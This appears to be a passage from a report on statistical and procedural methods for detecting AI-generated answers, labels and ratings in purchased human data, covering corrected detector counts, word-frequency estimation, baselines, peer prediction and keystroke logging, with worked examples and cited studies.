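| 2% | 0.9% | 29.2% |
| 2.78% | 0% | 28.6% |

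Buying more answers reduces the error from chance but not the error from using the wrong false positive rate. Chance alone could move the count of 278 by about 21 in either direction, which changes the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. In a delivery a hundred times larger, chance would change the estimate by a tenth as much. But a buyer who used a false positive rate of 1% when the real one was 2% would make the same error as before and be more confident in the estimate.

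The buyer needs a better measurement of the false positive rate. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 answers that the buyer knows people wrote, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so α could be from about 1.1% to 2.5%. Testing more human answers would narrow that range, but only if they resemble the honest answers in the delivery.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. The study applied the correction to a classifier that checks whether different reviewers of a paper make similar points. Its false positive rate of 3.2% was based on three mistakes in 94 test cases. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both error rates and a new sample of papers, and used the spread of the results as their margin of error.

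They also set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of cases, because the formula would otherwise give a negative share. An estimate of zero means only that the detector flagged no more answers than it would in an all-human delivery. That could easily happen if the seller had already filtered the delivery with the same detector, because t and f would both be close to zero for the remaining answers.

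### Counting words instead of flags

A buyer can also estimate the share without classifying individual texts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* and used it on peer reviews of research papers.

The researchers started with two sets of reference texts. The human set contained about 40,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2022. For the AI set, they gave GPT-4 the papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in each set, leaving out technical terms. Adjectives are useful because chatbots use some of them much more often than people do. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, "commendable" was 9.8 times as common as before and "meticulous" was 34.7 times as common.

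Let p(w) be the fraction of human sentences that contain the adjective w. The probability that a person would write a sentence x with a particular set of adjectives is then roughly

P(x) = product of p(w) for every adjective in x × product of (1 − p(w)) for every adjective not in x

This ignores word order and treats each adjective as independent of the others, which is crude but makes the calculation easy. Q(x) is the same quantity for AI, calculated from the AI reference set. If a fraction α of the sentences in a collection came from AI, the probability of seeing the sentence x is

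(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

The last step is to find the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. For each possible α, the method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the sentences, then takes the α with the highest total as the estimate.

With a single word, the method reduces to the corrected count. Suppose that an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and that it appears in 1.2% of the sentences in a delivery. The best estimate is

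α = (1.2% − 1%) / (11% − 1%) = 2%

The word's frequency in human writing serves as the false positive rate. If the honest workers in this delivery use the word in 1.2% of their sentences, the true AI-made share is zero. Using hundreds of words makes the estimate steadier, but it is still wrong if the workers' vocabulary differs from the reference set's in the same way a chatbot's does.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human reviews and known shares of AI text. The human reviews all predated ChatGPT and came from ICLR and two conferences whose reviews were not in the reference set, NeurIPS and CoRL.

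| True AI share | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The errors never exceed 2.4 percentage points, so a buyer can distinguish 10% from 25%, but not 2% from zero without correcting for the bias. A buyer could make that correction by finding the estimate in the table and looking up the true share that produced it, but would need to know which column applied. An estimate of 3.5% corresponds to a true share of about 2% in the ICLR column and just over 1% in the CoRL column.

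The method estimated a 1.6% AI share for ICLR reviews that contained no AI text. The margin of error was 0.1 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Liang and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sentences, but the proof assumes that P and Q are known exactly. In practice, both are estimated from reference texts with a simplified model of language, so adding sentences to the delivery doesn't make them more accurate.

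For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimates were 6.5% of sentences at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant increase. These reviews are about three years old, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current AI use.

The method estimates the share of sentences written by AI. If chatbots write answers twice as long as people do, a delivery in which AI wrote 2% of the answers will have an AI share of nearly 4% by sentence. Proofreading by ChatGPT raised the estimates by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, which matters little at 10% but a lot at 2%. When GPT-4 expanded a reviewer's bullet points into prose, the method counted almost all of the result as AI text, even though the ideas came from a person.

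The estimate also depends on which chatbot wrote the AI reference set. When Liang and colleagues built that set with GPT-3.5 and tested their method on GPT-4 text, it estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7%. A buyer would therefore need to update the reference texts as workers switch to newer chatbots.

In 2024 the word method was clearly better than counting flags. Two detectors that Liang and colleagues tried labelled either nearly all the sentences as AI-written or nearly none, whatever the true share. Detectors have since improved so much that counting flags is probably better when the AI-made share is small. If a detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of the buyer's kind of text, ignoring false positives would raise the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points, while the word method was off by about two points on conference reviews with no AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding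 Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports later uses of the method on texts including consumer complaints, job postings and press releases, with errors of up to 3.3 points for companies' press releases. The method is still useful as a cheap second check, especially if the seller has already filtered the delivery with the buyer's detector.

### Choosing the human baseline

Both methods compare the delivery with human writing from elsewhere, and people in different places and professions write differently. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) measures how much this matters for scientific abstracts. Wu and Yao divided publications from 2020 into 234 groups by country and field, sampled up to 2,000 from each and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the abstracts. They then built one baseline from all the groups and a separate baseline for each group, and used both approaches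 to estimate the AI share of abstracts from 2021.

The correct answer was essentially zero, because ChatGPT did not exist yet. The common baseline gave an average of 4.4%. Its estimates were below 1% for mathematics and physics but 17% for economics and management, and also 17% for arts, humanities and education. By country, they were about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia. A buyer who used such a baseline on answers about management could conclude that AI wrote a sixth of an entirely human delivery.

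Separate baselines reduced the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6, but the average stayed between 4% and 5%. So matching the baseline to the writers makes groups easier to compare, but the buyer still has to measure the AI share the method estimates for human text and subtract it.

The problem also appears in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than two million biomedical papers. Even before ChatGPT, Liang's method gave estimates of 5.7% for English-speaking countries and 3.8% for others. Afterwards, the estimates rose to 17.1% and 19.3%. The researchers focused on the increases because subtracting a group's earlier estimate from its later one removes any error that affects both equally.

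A buyer that knows when workers submitted their answers can use the same idea within a delivery. At ICLR 2024, the estimated AI share was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. Both figures may be too high or too low, but the difference between them is more reliable. A similar jump just before a delivery date would be a reason to ask the seller how it met its quota, although people may also write differently when they are hurried.

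A baseline usually comes from human text written before chatbots. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used web pages from before 2022 this way to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. They combined two detectors and allowed the false positive rate to vary with a page's language, length, type of site and position in the web's network of links. This was necessary because one detector made fewer mistakes than the other on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. After correction, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (range 22.9% to 24.4%).

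Even this careful correction left some error. For 2019, when language models had written very little of the web, the corrected estimates still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the site was. An error of that size barely affects the finding that AI text is now common on the web, but it would make a 2% share in a single delivery impossible to establish.

A developer can seldom find old human answers that match a new order, because few people wrote answers to such prompts before chatbots existed. It could instead create a baseline by paying people like the seller's workers to answer the same prompts under supervision. At the order's price of $10 each, 1,000 such answers would cost $10,000, plus the cost of supervision. That is a lot to spend on finding $2,000 worth of AI answers, but the developer could reuse the baseline for later orders of the same kind. People may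 write more carefully when supervised, so even this baseline could be slightly wrong.

### The limit for rare, weak signals

A buyer may only want to know whether a delivery contains any AI answers at all. Statisticians have studied this kind of question as the detection of rare and weak signals, where few items are unusual and none is obviously so on its own. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of detecting a biological attack early, when a few places may report slightly more of some symptom than usual but no single place has enough cases to cause alarm.

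Their approach began with a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level and is proud of the result. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce:

score = √n × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

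A score of 2 or more suggests that the result is not just chance. The same calculation works for a detector if the buyer replaces 0.05 with the detector's false positive rate. For the invented order, the score is about 18 if that rate is 1%, which would be overwhelming evidence of AI use, but zero if the rate is 2.78%.

Donoho and Jin's test, called higher criticism, calculates this score at many levels of strictness and takes the highest. Strict levels help when AI answers are very rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 answers are AI-made. At a threshold that flags 1% of human writing, they add at most 10 flags to about 100, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. At a threshold that flags one human answer in 10,000, the buyer expects one false flag, so five AI answers above it would stand out.

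There is a limit to what any such test can do. In Donoho and Jin's basic model, the scores of human texts follow a bell curve, and those of AI texts follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ standard deviations. They write the AI-made share as n^(−β), so a larger β means rarer AI texts, and the shift as μ = √(2ρ log n). Detection is possible only if

ρ > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
ρ > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

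Among 10,000 texts, 30 AI texts are detectable only if their scores are shifted by more than about 1.5 standard deviations. This limit rises to about 2.1 for 10 AI texts and about 2.8 for three. Below the limit, no test does much better than guessing. These figures are rough because the theory is exact only as the number of texts grows without bound. Cai and Wu (2012) derive the limit for scores that don't follow a bell curve in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*.

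This limit isn't what stops the buyer in the invented order. An AI-made share counts as rare in this theory only when there are fewer than about √n AI texts. Here √n is 100, and the delivery has 200 AI texts. In the bell-curve model, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations, which should be enough to reveal far fewer than 200 AI texts.

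The theory assumes that the buyer knows exactly how human answers score. Higher criticism gets its power from strict thresholds that only the most unusual human texts exceed. To estimate how many human answers in 10,000 score above such a threshold, the buyer would need a reference collection of many more than 10,000 answers, written by similar people. Because of this uncertainty about the baseline, the smallest AI-made share the buyer can detect is well above the theoretical limit.

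Extra information can help where higher criticism fails. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021) gives the example of a known variable that predicts which items are likely to be unusual. In a delivery of human data, the most useful such variable is the worker's identity.

### Grouping answers by worker

If the delivery includes worker IDs, the buyer can count flags for each worker. In the invented order, an honest worker with 50 answers would get 0.5 flags on average, and a worker who used a chatbot for all 50 would get 45. If the detector's errors are independent, a threshold of five flags separates the two almost perfectly. An honest worker has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching it, and the chance that any of the 196 honest workers does is about 3%. A worker who used a chatbot for every answer has practically no chance of staying below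 it.

Grouping flags by worker also helps when the false positive rate is uncertain. The 278 flags could mean that 2% of the delivery is AI-made, or that it is entirely human and the detector flags 2.78% of this kind of writing. Under the second explanation, each of the 200 workers would have about 1.4 flags if the false flags were spread evenly. If the buyer finds four workers with about 45 flags each and hardly any flags for the rest, an even error rate can't be the explanation. The buyer can then estimate α as 4 × 50 / 10,000 = 2% without knowing the false positive rate precisely.

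A detector that makes many mistakes can still be useful if its flags are counted per writer. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-made, only 16% of its flags are correct. But if 200 people wrote 50 of those essays each, and two of them used AI for all of theirs, the honest writers would average 2.5 flags and the AI users 47.5. A threshold of 20 flags would almost never misclassify a writer.

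Two studies tested grouping on real text from AI-generated websites, which resemble workers in that a site's pages often come from the same source. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) scored at least 15 pages from each of 120 sites with Binoculars, an open detector. Many human and AI pages had overlapping scores, but a simple classifier based on the spread of each site's scores identified all 120 sites correctly.

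*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a larger study, measured how much more accurately a classifier identifies AI-generated sites when it sees more pages from each. The human sites came from a 2014 web archive, and the researchers made AI versions of some of them by having language models rewrite each page. In nine out of ten trials, a classifier that saw one page per site missed at most 15.2% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages per site, these figures fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

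Most of that improvement came from the first five pages. If the errors on different pages were independent, 15 pages should have removed nearly all of them, but some sites were evidently misclassified as a whole. One of them, htmlbible.com, hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in language models' training data that its text is very predictable to them, and Binoculars classifies predictable text as AI-written. Checking more pages from the site therefore doesn't correct the error.

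A worker who writes formulaic legal prose might also have 30 of 50 answers flagged without ever using AI. Collecting more answers from that person would make the buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Grouping answers by worker can show that someone's writing consistently looks like AI, but it can't show why. To find out, the buyer needs different evidence, such as a sample the worker wrote under supervision.

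Grouping also works less well when workers use AI only sometimes, as many do. Among the master's applicants Isley and colleagues studied, those who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays out of five. In the hypothetical order, a worker who used a chatbot for 10 of 50 answers would still almost certainly reach five flags. The chance would fall to about 70% with five AI answers and about 1% with two.

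In the extreme case, the 200 AI answers could be spread over all 200 workers, one each. Each worker would average about 1.4 flags, the same as if every answer were human and the false positive rate were 2.78%. Grouping flags by worker would therefore add no information, and the buyer would have only the corrected count, with all its uncertainty. A subcontractor that generates answers to fill a quota and divides them among its workers' accounts would produce roughly this pattern, even if it didn't mean to hide anything.

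The classifier also rarely flags human text that AI has rewritten. He and Govindan had language models rewrite the pages of 328 human sites, and the classifier labelled at most three of those sites as AI-made in any trial. They intended this because they wanted to find only sites with little human input. A buyer who forbids AI rewriting would need a classifier trained to recognise it.

The buyer can group answers by subject even without worker IDs. In the earlier example, all 200 AI answers were among the 400 about farming in East Africa. The detector would flag about 182 of those 400 answers, or 45%, compared with 1% of the other 9,600. The gap here is large enough to justify an investigation. A gap between 1% and 3% would mean little, because Wu and Yao's results suggest that subjects differ in how much human writing on them resembles AI writing. Grouping by subject fails if the four chatbot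 users answered questions on every subject, as they might in a general order.

The buyer can group answers by worker only if the seller supplies worker IDs. Without them, the buyer can't count flags per person and has to rely on the total. An arbitrary number for each worker is enough, so protecting workers' privacy is a poor reason to withhold the IDs. Each number must also match the worker who wrote the answer. A seller who shuffled the numbers would spread the flags from the four chatbot users across all 200 workers, and the buyer might never notice from the delivered answers alone.

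## Finding AI answers among labels and ratings

Buyers cannot count flagged answers per worker when the answers are labels or ratings, which contain no text for a detector to score. They can instead compare each worker's choices with those of other workers and of an AI model. This comparison can identify workers who copy a model on most items, provided that people's judgements differ from the model's in consistent ways. It works poorly when workers blend a model's view with their own, and it can barely distinguish copying from experts' honest answers when those answers agree with the model's.

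### What a click gives away

A 200-word answer contains 200 word choices, while a yes/no label contains one choice and a ranking of four responses has only 24 possible orders. Suppose people prefer the longer of two responses 60% of the time and a chatbot does so 70% of the time. The chatbot is then only 7/6 times as likely as a person to choose the longer response, so one such choice is very weak evidence that a chatbot made it.

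Many ratings together can reveal more than a single one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained a classifier to separate human from AI ratings. It used the ratings themselves and features of the rated texts, such as length and complexity, because models tend to favour long and complex answers. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On HelpSteer2, where each answer is rated on several aspects, the classifier scored above 99% with only four judgements per judge. On HelpSteer3, where each judgement is a single preference between two answers, the best version scored 74%.

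Detection improved with more judgements from the same judge. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% with one judgement to 85.0% with 16. Reducing graded preferences to a choice of A or B lowered it from 72.9% to 57.7%, so a buyer should test the full ratings first. Mixing judgements from ten models lowered F1 on HelpSteer2 from 99.8% to 66.9%, and models whose answers people liked better were harder to detect. The classifier also needs ratings that the buyer knows are human, which are as hard to find as old human answers.

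### Test questions and agreement rates

Golden questions, the test items with known answers, do little against a worker who copies a good model. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers planted an error meant to be simple and visible. Gemma3 and o3-mini detected it, but only 24% of the crowd workers did. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included "reverse shibboleth" questions, meant to expose a machine. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, reply that Westwood overstates the danger to surveys and conflates distinct risks. For a buyer of labels, the relevant point is only that current models clearly can pass such checks.

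Raising the pass mark on golden questions makes the problem worse, because honest workers are more likely to fail than workers who copy answers from a more accurate model. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, an honest worker who is right 90% of the time passes in 74% of cases, while one who copies a model that is right 98% of the time passes in 98%.

Failing a comprehension check can still be a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin gave their survey's comprehension question to three chatbots, and all of them answered it correctly, so a worker who copied every answer from a chatbot would have passed. Yet only 67.4% of the participants they suspected of using AI got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some of the suspected participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

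Other evidence suggests that these checks don't separate people who see a model's suggestions from people who don't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 11.6% of responses to the understanding checks were wrong, and access to suggestions made no significant difference. Still, Velutharambath and colleagues found that attention checks were among researchers' most common measures against AI use, at 61.3%. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) treats carelessness and AI use as separate problems. Its researchers put three attention checks in every 30 posts, and they also blocked known browser agents and discarded labels if the worker had copied the post's text.

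Agreement between workers is the other common check. If five workers label each comment and one of them keeps disagreeing with the rest, the buyer suspects that worker. Workers who consult the same model will agree with one another more than honest workers do, so this check makes them look more reliable. They get the benefits of collusion without coordinating, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that collusion between workers can defeat golden questions too.

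One rater who copies answers from a model may leave the agreement rate unchanged. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For film ratings, alpha changed so little that the values counted as equivalent. For judgements of political claims, they couldn't establish equivalence, but a buyer might still not have spotted the model.

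### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers by how their answers relate to those of other workers, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Two people who read the same comment have the same evidence, so one person's label helps to predict the other's, while a label chosen at random does not. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying people on this basis and showed that, under certain assumptions, a worker who expects others to be honest earns most by being honest too.

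But uninformative answers can also be a stable outcome, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that workers can sometimes earn at least as much from them as from honest ones. For example, if everybody labels every comment "not toxic", their answers predict one another perfectly.

A later version called correlated agreement removes the reward for this. It adds a bonus when two workers agree on the same item and subtracts a penalty when their answers to different items agree. Suppose an honest worker labels 5% of comments toxic. Someone who always clicks "not toxic" agrees with that worker 95% of the time on the same comment, but also 95% of the time on different comments, so the score is zero. If two honest workers each label 5% of comments toxic, and both label the same 4% toxic, they agree 98% of the time on the same comment and 90.5% of the time on different comments, so the score is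 7.5 points.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings. The method compares a worker's ranking with one random peer's and counts the pairs of responses that both put in the same order. Two workers who copied the same model's ranking would agree on every pair, so rewarding agreement does not by itself discourage copying.

Correlated agreement for labels has the same weakness. A model gives different answers to different comments, so two workers who copy it agree much more on the same comment than on different ones, just as two careful people would.

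### Agreement that the AI label does not explain

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The buyer has a model label some or all of the items, then groups the items by the model's label. A worker who copied the model will have given the same label to every item in a group, so their penalty is as large as their bonus.

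For each AI label k, the method calculates how much more often two workers' labels h and l occur together than they would by chance:

Δ(h, l, k) = P(one worker says h and the other says l | AI says k) − P(one says h | AI says k) × P(the other says l | AI says k)

If Δ is positive, the pair h and l counts as agreement and T(h, l, k) is 1. Otherwise T is 0. For yes/no labels, two workers normally count as agreeing when they give the same answer. On a five-point scale, "A clearly better" and "A slightly better" might also count as agreement.

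The method then scores worker i one item at a time. It takes an item q and a random peer j who also labelled it, and picks another item q′ that j labelled and to which the AI gave the same label k. The score is

T(i's label for q, j's label for q, k) − T(i's label for q, j's label for q′, k)

The worker's final score is the average over all such draws, with each AI label weighted by how common it is.

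Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label 100 comments as toxic or not. The buyer's model labels 50 of them toxic. Carl copies his labels from the same model, so they are identical to the buyer's. Ana and Ben read the comments, and each labels 10 of the model's 50 toxic comments "not toxic". Four comments are in both sets of 10.

| The 50 comments the AI calls toxic | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
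| Ana: toxic | 34 | 6 |
| Ana: not toxic | 6 | 4 |

Ana and Ben agree on 38 of the 50 comments, or 76%. For the pair "toxic, toxic", Δ is 34/50 − (40/50 × 40/50) = 0.04, and for "not toxic, not toxic" it is 4/50 − (10/50 × 10/50) = 0.04. Both are positive, so both count as agreement. If the method paired Ana's labels with Ben's labels for other comments in the group, the labels would match 68% of the time. Their score is 76 − 68 = 8 points.

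Carl calls all 50 toxic. He agrees with Ana on 80% of them, but his label for one comment would match her labels for other comments in the group just as often, so he scores zero. If the other 50 comments follow the same pattern, Ana and Ben each average 4 points over their two peers and Carl averages zero. Ranking by plain agreement would have put Carl first, because he agrees with his peers 80% of the time, while Ana and Ben average 78%.

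All of Ana's score comes from the eight comments on which she and Ben both reject the AI label. With so few comments, chance could easily move the pair's 8-point score by about 4 points. The buyer therefore needs workers who have labeled many of the same items. It also needs worker IDs and has to pay at least two people to label each item.

### How well the method found simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. The first set contains 3,459 social media comments about political news, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers labelled each comment, and each worker labelled 73 on average. The second contains 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary workers and two experts from Prolific.

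No one knows which of these workers cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a model's answer on every item, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a small version of Gemma, Phi or Mistral. Others picked labels at random, and a third group gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the workers.

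The table gives the average AUC (here, the chance that a random original worker outscores a random copier) when the copiers used GPT-4. The Dawid-Skene method estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together. "Agreement against the AI" counts only the cases where two workers agree with each other but not with the model.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Agreement against the AI | Zhang and colleagues' method |
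|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The method's advantage over correlated agreement is small for comments and large for preferences. The advantage is also larger in the trials with the worst results. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the method's AUC was 0.77 or lower. The same cut-off for the other four methods was between 0.40 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

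The method's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the five models and four kinds of label, and the method was best or tied for best in 15 of the 20 combinations. Dawid-Skene did better on preferences when the copiers used GPT-3.5 or Phi, perhaps because those models' choices were poor enough to stand out. The buyer doesn't always need to have a model label every item, since labels for half of them were enough to beat correlated agreement in all but one combination, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough.

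These results are good for research but too weak to justify accusing a worker. If honest workers' and cheats' scores followed bell curves of equal width, at an AUC of 0.85 a threshold that caught half of the cheats would also catch about 7% of honest workers. With four cheats among 200 workers, the buyer would flag two cheats and about 14 honest people. As with detectors, the scores are a reason to look more closely at someone's work, not to withhold pay. The AUC also covers the random and majority-label cheats, so it doesn't show how well the method finds copiers alone.

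### Copying some items and blending judgements

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works against every form of cheating if the buyer's AI labels account for nearly everything that a copier's labels share with the truth and with other copiers' labels. This strong assumption failed in their data, because two runs of the same model still had something in common after the researchers accounted for a third run.

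A weaker assumption is enough if workers either judge an item honestly or copy (or guess) without judging it. After the buyer accounts for the AI labels, two honest workers' labels must still have more in common than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker. This held in almost every test in which the buyer and the copiers used the same model. Before the researchers accounted for another run of GPT-4, its preference labels were more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. Afterward, the two experts' labels had more in common.

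The exception also involved GPT-4 and preferences. Two GPT-4 copiers still had more in common than two people did (0.256 versus 0.225 on the researchers' measure), so if most workers copied GPT-4, they could outscore the honest ones. The method probably did well in the simulations because at most a fifth of the workers were copiers, so it usually compared a copier with an honest worker.

Someone who copies AI labels for only some items gets a score in between. If Ana copied the AI label for a random 40% of the comments, her expected score with Ben would fall from 8 points to 4.8. She can't gain by copying, but with only 100 comments the buyer might not notice the drop.

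Blending is different because the worker's own judgement still affects the label. Suppose Ana and Ben look at the AI label first and change it only when it is obviously wrong. In the group of 50, they both change the same four labels and accept the rest. They agree on all 50 comments, while Ana's label on one comment would match Ben's label on a different comment about 85% of the time. Their score is therefore about 15 points, nearly double what they got for independent work. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that blending can score higher than honest work if the copiers' AI labels share something that the buyer's AI labels don't account for.

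They regard such strategies as complex and impractical for a worker who wants to save effort. That is reasonable for their example, in which a worker judges every item and then combines that judgment with the model's by a fixed rule. But accepting most suggestions and correcting the obvious mistakes, as in post-editing, is much less work. A seller who gave its workers AI labels to approve could deliver data that scores better on this test than independent human labels would.

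### When experts and models agree

The method depends on people disagreeing with the model on the same items. Its test data came from tasks on which GPT-4 was the strongest model, and current models are much better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three political science PhD students, all applying the same instructions to texts from 14 published studies. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students agreed more with these models (0.29 to 0.44) than with one another (0.28).

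The models also split over the same texts as the students, and most models were more likely to change their answers on those texts when the researchers slightly reworded the instructions. This is the worst case for Zhang and colleagues' method. Suppose that 96 of 100 items are clear, and that everyone, including the model, gives them the same label. On the other four, each person and each run of the model is equally likely to choose either label. An honest expert then differs from the buyer's AI labels on about two items, and so does someone who copies from a fresh run of the model, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart.

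Other studies report even closer agreement. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed with a model on 95.7% of annotations and with one another on 92.6%. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted web documents into categories, and each of them agreed more with two models than with the other people. On such tasks, a buyer who received AI labels may have lost little except money, unless it wanted to know how people disagree on hard cases.

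Agreement among humans and agreement among models can also differ widely. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders labelling whether a text described people singing together had a kappa of 0.92, while pairs of models averaged 0.27 (kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). Honest workers would be much easier to recognise on that task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people, the method could reward workers for sharing the same human mistakes.

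### When the buyer does not know the model

The method works best when the buyer and the copier use the same model, but the buyer seldom knows which model the copier used. When items were grouped by a different model's labels, a copier often still had much more in common with honest workers than a random clicker did. How well one model substitutes for another depends on the task. Nakamura and colleagues' models mostly agreed on clear texts, but in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models given identical prompts for judging medical answers had an average kappa of only 0.118.

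Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker separately against every model the copiers might have used, then keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should score fairly well against all of them, while a copier should score badly against at least one. This was again the most consistent method when they tested it on copiers who chose between two models, both of which the buyer also had. They did not test a case where the buyer's list left out the model a copier used. Each extra model also gives an honest worker another chance to score low by bad luck.

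Workers who copy AI answers are easier to detect if each uses a different model. Their labels then have less in common, so older methods such as Dawid-Skene can pick them out as unusual. This works less well if the models are all good, because their labels will resemble both one another and the honest workers' labels.

### Tests through a trained model

Another way to look for AI-made data is to test a model trained on it. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed tests for auditors who can use a model but can't see its training data. To test a text classifier, the auditor trains some reference classifiers on human text and others on text that is partly or wholly AI-generated. Classifiers trained on AI text tend to be more confident about new AI text, so the auditor runs the target classifier on a set of AI-generated texts and compares its average confidence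 with a threshold chosen using the reference classifiers.

With 200 queries, this kind of test was right about 87% of the time for classifiers and 88% for models that write summaries. The researchers tested small models adapted to one task, not large language models. The result applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't show which items were AI-made or how many there were.

A buyer who has the delivered data can examine it directly and has little need for such a test. The test is more useful to a customer who buys a finished classifier and wants to know what data it was trained on. It also relies on patterns in AI-generated text. If people wrote the comments and a chatbot supplied only the labels, the classifier would have no AI text to learn from, and the test would probably find nothing.

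## Recording how the work is done

When a worker uses a chatbot only to choose labels, the delivered data may contain no trace of it. The platform where people do the work can record much more, including typing, pasting and screen contents. This process data is good evidence when a worker pastes in a long text all at once. It reveals little about a worker who copies by hand from a phone, and the recordings that come closest to showing this also intrude most on workers' privacy.

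### Pasting and typing

A web page can log a worker's actions without any extra software on the worker's computer. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) documents Crowd_Frame, a crowd-work tool that records the mouse's position every tenth of a second and saves any text the worker pastes. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists other common signals: the time between key presses, how long the worker holds each key, backspace use and switches to another window.

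Pasting is the most useful of these signals, but many people paste for innocent reasons. In the first Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, their detector classed 55% of summaries as AI-written when workers had copied and pasted, and 9% when they had not. Since 53% of workers had copied and pasted, a rule that flagged all their summaries would have caught about 87% of those the detector classed as AI-written, along with about 36% of those it classed as human.

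A buyer can reduce these errors by looking at what the worker pasted. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of responses, so they ignored passages under ten words and text that people had moved within the survey. One participant's paste included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's page, which the participant deleted before submitting. Even the stricter rule can flag an honest person who drafts in a word processor, and it can miss someone who pastes only one or two answers.

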